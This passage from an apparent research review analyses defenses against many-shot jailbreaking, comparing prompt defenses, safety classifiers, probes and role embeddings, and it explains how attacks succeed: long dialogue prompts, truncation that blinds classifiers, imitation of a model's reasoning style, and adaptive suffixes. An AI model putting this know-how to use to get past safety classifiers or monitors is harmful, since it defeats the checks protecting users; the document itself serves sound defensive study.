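| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

Adding two refusals to the prompt nearly eliminated the one-example attack. It weakened the ten-example attack about as much as removing four of the harmful examples would have.

Anil and colleagues tested the defense on Claude 2.0 with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. They recorded Claude's refusals to 20 harmful questions that were not in the test set and checked the refusals by hand. They then placed the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs before every attack. At 205 shots, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%.

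According to the paper's main text, these figures are for deception requests, but its appendix describes 256 test questions drawn from all the harm categories. The 61% baseline fits the appendix's description better, because 205-shot attacks in the main experiments succeeded on 72.7% of deception requests and on an average of 59.2% across the four categories.

A seven-point drop on 256 questions could be partly due to chance, but the defense had a similarly small effect at every length tested. Judging by the success rates in the main experiments, adding 20 refusals lowered the success rate about as much as removing 45 of the 205 shots. Each refusal therefore offset roughly two harmful examples, as in the ten-example attack on Vicuna. Anil and colleagues concede that more refusals might counter longer attacks, but they consider a defense that has to grow with the attack impractical.

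### A warning before and after the attack

Cautionary Warning Defense adds fixed text before and after the user's prompt. The opening paragraph tells the model that the coming question may try to trick it into going against its values, and that it is free to refuse. It adds that the question may also be harmless, so the model should consider the intent carefully. The closing sentence reminds the model to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles. The two texts total just over 70 words, while the longest attacks ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

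With this text in place, the success rate at 205 shots fell from 61% to 2%, or about 5 questions in 256. It was also low with fewer shots. The classifier that judged the answers disagreed with human labels about 2% of the time, so most of the remaining successes may be classification errors.

Anil and colleagues note that their warning is closely related to an earlier defense, Self-Reminder. The version reproduced in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also puts text on both sides of the user's query. That text explicitly tells the model not to produce harmful content and doesn't mention that the query may be harmless.

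In their post on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues attribute the drop from 61% to 2% to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". They compare it to Anthropic's handling of election questions, which involved identifying relevant queries and offering extra context. In the paper, the 2% comes from the fixed warning, with no classifier choosing which prompts receive it. The two accounts would be compatible if Anthropic planned to use a classifier to identify suspicious prompts and add the warning only to those.

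A system that used a classifier to decide which prompts receive the warning would have a different success rate. If the classifier missed 10% of attacks, and those attacks succeeded as often as undefended ones, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 8%. The published experiment measures how well the warning works once a prompt has received it, but not how often a classifier would find the right prompts.

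The success rate also doesn't measure how much a defense impairs ordinary use. Anil and colleagues left that evaluation to future work and wrote in their post that Anthropic was still studying the trade-offs for usefulness, including in the Claude 3 models.

The sentence about harmless questions was presumably meant to limit refusals of harmless requests, but the paper doesn't measure whether it does. One test would count how often the warning makes Claude refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Another would use long prompts that contain harmful text for a legitimate reason, such as a moderator's collection of abusive messages to sort into categories.

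### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues introduced SafeEnd in May 2026. It adds one fixed example after the user's question. The example is a request for help bypassing system security checks, followed by a short refusal. They chose this design because they believe harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning and a refusal can reverse the effect.

They tested it on two open models and two that they could reach only through an API, using requests from HarmBench. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, judged the answers. The success rates for the standard many-shot attack were:

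| Model | No defense | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, attack success rates with SafeEnd were between 3.8% and 4.5%. SafeEnd helped the open models much more than GPT-4o. It removed 93% of successful attacks on Llama but only 56% of those on GPT-4o, where the attack rarely worked even without the defense. The prompts for GPT-4o were also short, averaging 2,649 tokens including the refusal.

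SafeEnd also did better than two fine-tuning methods, MTSA and MUSE, which left the attack success rate against Llama on HarmBench at 28.0% and 25.0%. Both methods were designed to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so these results don't show how SafeEnd compares with the best training against many-shot prompts.

The paper is inconsistent about how long the attacks were. Its main table lists undefended success rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen as 32-shot results. But according to the text on longer attacks, Llama reached 63.5%, its highest undefended rate, at 64 shots, and Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256.

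The table may instead give each model's highest rate across all the lengths tested. That would also fit the SafeEnd column, since the text gives 4.2% and 3.5% as upper limits for Llama and Qwen between 32 and 256 shots. If so, the contrast is still large, but a reader can't tell how many shots produced any one figure. For Qwen at 32 shots, the drop would start from 22.0% instead of 39.5%.

The undefended rate for Llama is also high compared with other work. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) reports a peak of 43.0% on HarmBench with the same model and judge, even though it counts a request as a success if any of three attempts worked. Each team wrote its own attack examples, which could account for the gap. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking defenses.

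Ma and colleagues also found that Llama answered 26.0% of HarmBench requests with no shots. They attribute this to copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark and which most models answer. If Chen and colleagues used the full benchmark, SafeEnd's 4.2% is well below the rate for direct requests. The added refusal would then block answers the model normally gives, as well as undo the attack.

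### How a harmless question is answered when a refusal follows it

SafeEnd adds its example to every prompt, including harmless ones. A request for help with arithmetic is therefore followed by a different question and a refusal. Read literally, the prompt leaves the model nothing to answer, because the last question already has a reply. The model might repeat the refusal or go back to the arithmetic.

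The outcome probably depends on how the example is formatted. The developer could put it inside the user's message, as part of one request, or present it as separate turns of the conversation. Chen and colleagues don't say which they did.

Results on ordinary tasks suggest that the models usually answered the original question rather than the appended one. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama scored 78.1 without SafeEnd and 77.8 with it. A model that kept answering the appended question would have scored close to zero. Across all four models and seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 0.7 points, for Gemini on LongBench v2, a test of long documents. Llama's result on that test is less informative because its score without SafeEnd, 27.0, is barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

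The researchers also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, using two sets of questions written for that purpose:

| | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd added few refusals, far fewer than MUSE, although Qwen's refusal rate on OKTest doubled. It added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query, while In-Context Defense with ten example refusals added 0.3 seconds.

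These figures are reassuring only if the attack tests used the same formatting. Otherwise, some of the drop in successful attacks could come from the model responding to the appended question instead of the attacker's. Llama Guard would rate the resulting refusal as safe, even though the model never dealt with the harmful request.

The paper also gives no separate result for the harmless prompts that most resemble an attack. Users often give a model dozens of harmless examples so that it will continue the pattern, and a refusal at the end might break that pattern too. The parity task that Ackerman and Panickssery used on their fine-tuned model would be a suitable test.

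### Whether the last position explains the difference

The successful defenses have one thing in common: they put text after the user's question.

| Added text | Position | Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals | Before the attack | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% |
| 10 refusals | Before the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 refusal | Before the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 58.0% |
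| 1 refusal | Middle of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 refusal | After the question | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| 2 warnings | Before the attack and after the question | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% |

The three rows with one refusal are the best evidence, because Chen and colleagues changed only the refusal's position. The pattern was the same on AdvBench, with success rates of 69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5%. At the start of the prompt, ten refusals worked only slightly better than one, so position mattered far more than the number of refusals.

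The formula in which each refusal cancels one harmful example can't explain this, because it doesn't include the order of the examples. The model may give more weight to recent text. The added text may also work by interrupting the pattern of a compliant answer immediately following every question. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could append a neutral passage of the same length. If it also stopped most attacks, the interruption would matter more than the refusal.

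For Cautionary Warning Defense, the role of position is less certain. Anil and colleagues didn't test either warning alone, so the opening warning could produce much of the effect. A test on another model, Llama, makes that less likely. Ma and colleagues put a safety reminder in its system prompt, ahead of the attack, and tested 50 requests. At 64 shots the reminder lowered the success rate from 48% to 42%, but at 128 shots the rate was 44% with the reminder and 42% without it. In-Context Defense did no better in the same test.

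In 2023, before Anthropic tested In-Context Defense, Wei and colleagues suggested that a developer could put refusals after the conversation instead of before it. Anthropic's 54% result counts against refusals placed before the conversation, not against refusals in general. Wei and colleagues compared reminders with refusals on the same models, as did Ma and colleagues, but both groups put the text before the attack. Neither Anil and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared the two with the text placed after the user's question.

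The last position appeals to defenders because the attacker's text can't come after it. But the attacker can still tailor the earlier text to the defense, especially when the added words never change. Wei and colleagues found that such tailoring can matter a great deal for a different attack, the optimized suffix. On Vicuna, adding two refusals to the prompt cut the success rate of suffixes made on other models from 60% to 4%. When the suffixes were optimized with the refusals taken into account, the rate fell only from 95% to 75%. Chen and colleagues leave broader tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

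### Why a low success rate does not reveal the exponent

Anil and colleagues judged fine-tuning by the NLL curve and prompt defenses by the success rate, so their paper doesn't compare the two on the same measure. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues published an NLL curve for a defended prompt. A success rate can stay near zero even when the curve is steep, if the curve hasn't yet reached the danger threshold.

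In a hypothetical example, the harmful answer is one word long and two defenses both have an offset of zero. Defense A leaves the exponent at 0.5 and raises C to 76. Defense B reduces the exponent to zero and has a C of 5.3.

| Shots | NLL with A | Success rate with A | NLL with B | Success rate with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.9 | Below 0.001% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 9.5 | 0.008% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
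| 205 | 5.3 | 0.5% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 9% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 2,900 | 1.4 | 24% | 5.3 | 0.5% |

A test with 256 questions and up to 205 shots would record about one successful attack at most lengths with B, and zero or one with A. Chance and classification errors would easily hide this difference. At 2,900 shots, about as many as fit in a million-token window, A fails on a quarter of requests. The NLL values in the first two rows are enough to distinguish the two defenses.

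Attack success rates against SafeEnd stayed low from 32 to 256 shots, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the defense doesn't weaken as attacks get longer. This reading risks the same mistake, because none of the results rules out a curve like A's. The evidence from Llama is weak because the undefended attack peaked at 64 shots, so it wasn't getting more successful over most of that range. Qwen is a better test because its undefended rate nearly doubled while its defended rate stayed at or below 3.5%. Defended rates also held steady for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, at no more than 2.1% and 2.5%, but their undefended rates reached only 10.7% and 12.1%.

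An NLL curve could show how the added text affects the model. If the text supplies a fixed amount of evidence for refusing, it should act like a lower starting probability of harm, and a long enough attack would overcome it. If the text leads the model to treat the dialogues as staged, the curve should level out at a higher offset. A curve that was flat from the first shot would suggest that the model had stopped learning from the harmful examples.

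Outside researchers could make this measurement for SafeEnd now, because the weights of Llama and Qwen are public. They would compute the NLL of the same harmful answers with and without the appended refusal, from one shot up to the limit of the context window. They would first have to settle the formatting, which determines where the harmful answer begins. They would also need judged answers, because the appended refusal may change how the model words its reply. Only Anthropic could run the equivalent test of the warning on Claude 2.0.

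## Tests of classifiers and evidence from deployed systems

A developer can also use a separate classifier to block harmful exchanges without changing the model or the prompt. The classifier may read the prompt, the answer or both. The model's intercept and exponent stay the same, so a test of this defense should measure the curve for the whole system.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability h(n) after n shots, and the classifier misses a share m(n) of those cases. The attack then succeeds with probability h(n)·m(n), so

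−log(success rate) = −log h(n) − log m(n)

A classifier that always misses 5% of cases adds 3.0 to the system's curve at every prompt length. The curve can't fall below 3.0 even if the model complies every time, so the classifier has the same effect as raising the offset. But the share it misses may change as the prompt grows. The next table combines Claude 2.0's measured success rates on deception requests with three invented classifiers.

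| Shots | No classifier | Misses 5% at every length | Misses 5%, then 20%, then 60% | Each shot has a 5% chance of triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 1.8% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 3.6% | 43.6% | 0.002% |

In the last column, extra shots make the model more likely to comply but also give the classifier more chances to catch the attack, so long attacks succeed less often than short ones.

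Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers that look for misuse. Anthropic therefore expects the two to be similarly aligned. Their many-shot curves should also match if researchers measure them with the classifiers switched off.

### Screening the prompt

A prompt classifier can block an attack before the model writes anything. Many-shot prompts should be easy to recognize because they contain dozens of openly harmful dialogues.

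In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a prompt classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to protect GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The ordinary many-shot attack had a success rate of zero, so they altered it to get past the classifier and give their benchmark successful attacks to measure.

"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" mainly studies how quickly a developer can respond to a new jailbreak. The researchers took one successful example of each of six attack types, had a language model write about 1,000 variations per type, and retrained the classifier on them. This cut the average success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on modified versions. They set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary user requests rose only slightly.

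Those factors are averages over all six attack types. Peng and colleagues show the many-shot results separately only in graphs. The modified many-shot attack used more shots, but Llama Guard 2 can process only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts. If each shot took roughly 340 tokens, as in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0, the classifier would receive at most about 24 shots, however many the prompt contained. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a classifier can process a very long prompt reliably.

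General-purpose classifiers do worse against jailbreaks that don't look harmful. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), an automated attack called PAIR succeeded more than half the time against a Llama model protected by either of two existing classifiers. One, from OpenAI, also significantly increased refusals of harmless requests.

### Screening the answer as the model writes it

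A classifier that reads only the model's answer has an advantage against many-shot jailbreaking, because its input excludes the prompt, whether that contains 8 shots or 800. Adding shots can change its miss rate only by changing the answers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic combined a prompt classifier with an answer classifier. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users see text as the model writes it.

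When the answer classifier stops an answer partway, the user may already have seen something dangerous. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but that includes 117 answers (1.17% of the total) that the classifier stopped only after the visible part was already harmful.

The researchers first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. The ten target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

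In a random sample of the participants' prompts, 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much less disruptive. It reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 refusals.

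These results are for jailbreaks in general, and Sharma and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for many-shot prompts. They say that the answer classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, and they built their automated tests partly from published attacks, including Anil and colleagues' work. They also note that none of the successful attacks on the prototype used the technique. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many participants tried it or how many shots they used.

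The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. The version for chemical weapons is meant to let through content about phishing scams and computer hacking, because they have nothing to do with chemistry. Most of the requests in the original many-shot experiments, such as those about deception or discrimination, would also fall outside its scope, so the system's curve for them would be almost the same as the model's own.

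### Judging the prompt and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" to catch answers that look harmless until they are read with the question. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated.

This took more compute, so the next version had a lightweight classifier read everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The final version used a linear probe for the first step, which is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block those exchanges.

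In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions. Computation is measured relative to the researchers' version of the older system.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
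| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If queries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

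Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Their own measurement of the older design, 0.073%, is a fairer baseline and shows a much smaller improvement. The two-stage system without a probe refused less traffic than the final one.

As with the earlier system, the attacks were not limited to many-shot jailbreaking. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

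A classifier that judges the whole exchange may be more vulnerable to many-shot attacks than one that judges only the answer, because it also has to read the shots. A probe may be vulnerable for a different reason, because it relies on the activity of the model under attack. SafeEnd's developers found that harmful examples moved a model's internal representation of a request toward the region for harmless prompts. A probe that relies on the same signal could become less likely to flag a harmful request as the model becomes more likely to comply with it.

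Nobody has shown that this happens to the production probe, which uses activity from every layer and was trained on jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues analyzed probes on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, but they cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. That limit fits about 59 shots of the length used against Claude 2.0, far fewer than the longest attacks contain.

### Whether classifiers weaken with length

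The best direct evidence comes from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested six openly available safety classifiers on 320 many-shot prompts. On average, the classifiers detected 93.3% of the attacks at about 4,000 words but only 39.4% at about 64,000. In the formula for the whole system, the protection contributed by the classifier falls from 2.7 to 0.5.

The average hides a split between the classifiers:

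| Classifier | Many-shot prompts detected, all lengths |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 100% |
| PolyGuard | 99.7% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 80.6% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 75.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 10.6% |

PolyGuard missed one prompt and Qwen3Guard missed none. The average detection rate at the longest length was 39.4%, so the other four classifiers must have detected only about 9% of attacks on average. Length therefore nearly disables some classifiers, but not all. The underlying model doesn't explain the difference, since the best and worst classifiers in the table both started from Qwen3 8B.

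YuFeng-XGuard produced no valid verdict in 88.1% of cases, which Chen, Wu and Hu attribute to the examples in the prompt taking over its output. Most of these classifiers are language models, so they can also pick up patterns from a prompt full of examples.

A different experiment helps separate this effect from dilution. The researchers hid a short unsafe passage in Wikipedia text, and detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1% as they lengthened the surrounding text from 256 to 32,768 words. When they filled the same space by repeating the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. They conclude that dilution is the main reason classifiers miss unsafe text in long documents.

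That explanation fits many-shot prompts less well, because almost all of their text is harmful. In that respect they resemble the repeated passages, yet detection fell by 54 points for many-shot prompts and 18 for the repeated passages. The comparison is rough, since the many-shot prompts were up to about twice as long and the sets of classifiers may have differed. But it suggests that something about the examples themselves, not just the amount of text, lowered detection.

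The researchers split each prompt into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each chunk, and blocked the prompt if any chunk looked unsafe. With this method, all six classifiers detected every many-shot attack in the test. A 512-word chunk holds only about two shots of the length used against Claude 2.0, so no chunk contains enough examples for the classifier to learn from. The result is close to the last column of the invented table, in which every extra shot is another chance to catch the attack.

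Splitting the text also causes more false alarms. On the hidden-passage test, it raised the share of safe texts that the classifiers flagged from 16.9% to 29.4%. Longer prompts are more likely to be blocked by mistake because one wrongly flagged chunk blocks the whole prompt. If a classifier wrongly flags one chunk in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will block 22% of harmless prompts that contain 250 chunks. The many-shot test contained only attacks, so it can't be used to measure how often the method would block a legitimate collection of harmful text.

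Probes can also fail on long prompts, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts placed a harmful request alongside large amounts of computer code. Except where noted in the table, the researchers trained the probes only on shorter prompts.

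| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with a short moving window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
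| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to classify | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The moving-window probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. It did nearly as well on long attacks as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Google has since deployed probes based on these findings with Gemini.

These figures show that good scores on short prompts don't rule out almost total failure on long ones. They shouldn't be read as many-shot results, because averaging fails when only a small part of the text is harmful, and almost all of a many-shot prompt is harmful.

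Other tests of long inputs are also incomplete. The long-context benchmark for *AprielGuard* (2025), another safety classifier, stops at 32,000 tokens, less than half the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) should suit long inputs because it keeps a running memory as it processes text and is trained on labels for individual chunks. However, it is meant to monitor AI agents for cyber misuse rather than to detect many-shot prompts.

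### Results from deployed models

Companies now combine classifiers with safety training. OpenAI says it protects GPT-6 Astra through the model's own refusals, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of abuse. It had already added classifiers that read internal activity for GPT-5.6. For Astra, it put more work into the model itself, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

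In the Astra system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says Astra is also more robust "across longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of messages or actions. According to the company's safety overview, Astra also responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human attackers, with fewer unnecessary refusals.

These are general jailbreak results, and the 91.5% figure can't show how the success rate changes with the number of shots.

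### Limits on what users can submit

A developer can also limit the length of the input. A cap of 4,000 tokens, for example, would leave room for about 12 shots of the length used in the longest attacks. Claude 2.0 complied with at most 1.2% of harmful requests at 8 shots, so this cap would probably block most of those attacks. It would be less effective against attacks that elicit insults, which succeeded half of the time at about 8 shots.

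The cap would severely restrict ordinary users. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average input of about 19,300 tokens, nearly five times the cap. A strict limit makes more sense for a narrow product, such as a customer service assistant that never needs to read long documents.

Another option is to restrict who can write text in the assistant's role. Developers who connect to a model through an API can often submit an earlier conversation, including the assistant's side. The company running the model could keep its own record of each conversation and accept only assistant turns that match it. This would keep invented answers out of the genuine assistant role, but developers could no longer edit past answers or bring in conversations from another system.

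The restriction also wouldn't stop the attack by itself, because an attacker can put the whole invented dialogue in one prompt, as in the version Anil and colleagues describe. It would have much the same effect as input sanitization, which left the curve for Llama 3.1 8B sloping downward.

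## Experiments on authorship, training length and reasoning

Input sanitization removes genuine role tags, but a model can still treat the invented answers in a prompt much like its own. If it gave them no more weight than other text a user pasted in, extra examples should have little effect and the slope should flatten. Some researchers have tried to make models distinguish invented answers from their own. Others have studied whether training on short attacks protects against long ones, and whether a model resists better when it reasons before answering.

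### A role vector on every token

Role tags mark only where one speaker stops and another starts, so a token in the middle of a long message has no label of its own. Role embeddings label every token. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The company running the model knows which text came from the user, so it can add one fixed vector to every user token and a different one to every assistant token. An attacker can type fake tags but can't change these vectors.

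Cem Anil, the lead author of the 2024 study, proposed the idea. Ackerman and Panickssery first tested it on Llama 3, in the interim report that preceded their fine-tuning paper. One version added the vectors once, at the model's input. A stronger version added them at every layer except the last, changing a token's internal vector h to

h′ = h − (h·r)r − (h·s)s + γ‖h‖r

Here r and s are vectors of length 1, r for the token's true author and s for the other role, and γ was 0.5. If r and s are perpendicular, the two subtractions remove whatever the text contributed in those directions. The last term adds a fixed amount in the true author's direction, so the wording can't alter the label.

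Without any training, the vectors made the slope less steep, but they also made proper refusals less likely. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples removed that side effect. Both versions then flattened the curve more than the same fine-tuning did without vectors, the every-layer version more so. The researchers measured the slope directly but did not estimate the offset separately.

Adding vectors at every layer weakened harmless in-context learning. On number-sequence problems, the model with these vectors did worse than the model fine-tuned without them, and its curve was flatter, meaning it improved less with extra examples. A lasting fix has to keep this curve steep. The researchers suspected that 2,000 examples were too few for a finished model to learn what the vectors meant, so they proposed introducing the vectors at the start of instruction tuning instead.

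### Why the vectors did not beat fine-tuning

The later paper reversed the main finding. In its appendix, Ackerman and Panickssery write that they "found it impossible to reliably beat the performance of fine-tuning alone". They tried five kinds of vector, at different layers and strengths. Three came from contrasts in the model's own activity, such as the difference between text inside user tags and text inside assistant tags. The fourth was random, and the model learned the fifth during training.

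When used without training, the vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disturbed ordinary in-context learning. Training with them did not solve the problem. Better fine-tuning data can't explain the reversal, because the vectors had no reliable advantage even before the researchers improved the data. The interim result probably depended on its particular settings.

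One further experiment helps explain the failure. The researchers first taught the model what the vectors meant, using tasks it could solve only by reading them. One task gave the model random tokens, half marked as the user's and half as the assistant's, and required it to repeat the assistant's, which it learned to do perfectly. It also managed close variants, such as repeating only the first assistant token, but did poorly when asked whether the user or the assistant had written a passage. The training had no effect on whether the model refused many-shot attacks.

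A model can read an authorship label and still follow the examples. This makes sense because users also write harmless examples, and a model that ignored them all would lose a useful ability. The label only identifies the author, so the model still has to learn which of that author's examples to follow.

### Segment embeddings

A similar method did better against a different attack, prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted text into system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. The model learned one vector for each category during fine-tuning and added the matching vector to each token at the input. They argue that ordinary role tags are a weak signal in long prompts because so few tokens carry it, which would also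 apply to many-shot prompts.

One of their tests contains a single fabricated reply followed by a new instruction, which makes it the one most like a many-shot attack. The next table gives the share of these attacks that Llama 2 13B resisted. "Attack data" means that the training set included injected instructions for the model to ignore.

| Training data | Position of injected text | Plain text labels | Special tag tokens | Segment embeddings |
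|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End | 4.8% | 7.2% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 1.9% | 13.0% | 34.1% |
| With attack data | End | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| With attack data | Beginning and end | 85.6% | 91.4% | 99.5% |

Segment embeddings helped a lot when the model had never trained on attacks. When the training data included attacks, special tag tokens alone reached 100% on the familiar version, and adding the embeddings raised the score on the unfamiliar version by about eight points. As in the Llama experiments on many-shot prompts, most of the improvement came from training on attacks.

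These are success rates for one fabricated reply, so they don't give a slope. Wu and colleagues trained and tested only on single-turn conversations, and acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against adaptive jailbreaks. General ability held up in these runs, with scores on the AlpacaEval benchmark within about 1.5 points of the alternatives, but AlpacaEval doesn't test whether a model still learns a new task from examples.

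The method also suits prompt injection better than many-shot jailbreaking. A model should never obey instructions in outside data, so the label alone determines how it should respond. In a many-shot attack, the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows. Two related designs aim to separate instructions from other text. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, and *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) leaves a gap in the position numbers between system and user text.

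### Style outweighs tags

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They took neutral passages from the web, wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn, and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

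The researchers applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes private reasoning before it answers. The probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the probability was again 85%, and the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user.

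The result was similar for ordinary user messages in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers tagged these messages as output from a tool, the probe still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Text also looked less like a system instruction the later it appeared, and inserting more system tags did not change this.

The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. In one experiment, the prompts included text that imitated the model's reasoning. Rewriting that text in plain language, with the same argument, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. In a separate test of 1,000 prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

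Ye and colleagues describe many-shot jailbreaking as an imitation of the assistant's earlier answers but did not test it. They measured success rates and probe scores, not slopes, and made no change to the models that could have harmed in-context learning. Their findings still fit Anil and colleagues' result that changing the tags did not change the exponent. If a model infers the speaker mainly from how text reads, deleting or replacing the tags removes only a minor clue.

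In an informal write-up from June 2026, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, the researchers add that leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think the models discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, so style would still determine which text the models treat as their own.

### The dispute over cause

A probe score can predict whether an attack will succeed without measuring what causes the success. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions and found effects in the same direction. He then tried to change the model's internal role signal without changing the text.

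His first method, pushing the model's activity along the probe's "reasoning" direction, was too weak to show whether the signal was only a by-product. It hardly changed the success rate, and neither did pushing along a direction built specifically to separate compliance from refusal.

His second method copied the internal activity for the plain-language version of an attack into a run of the successful version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop isn't evidence of anything specific to roles.

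Two of Mogford's other observations count somewhat against the causal claim. About 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe predicted success poorly among attacks written in the same style. He considers the question unresolved, which seems right for a test of 16 questions on one model.

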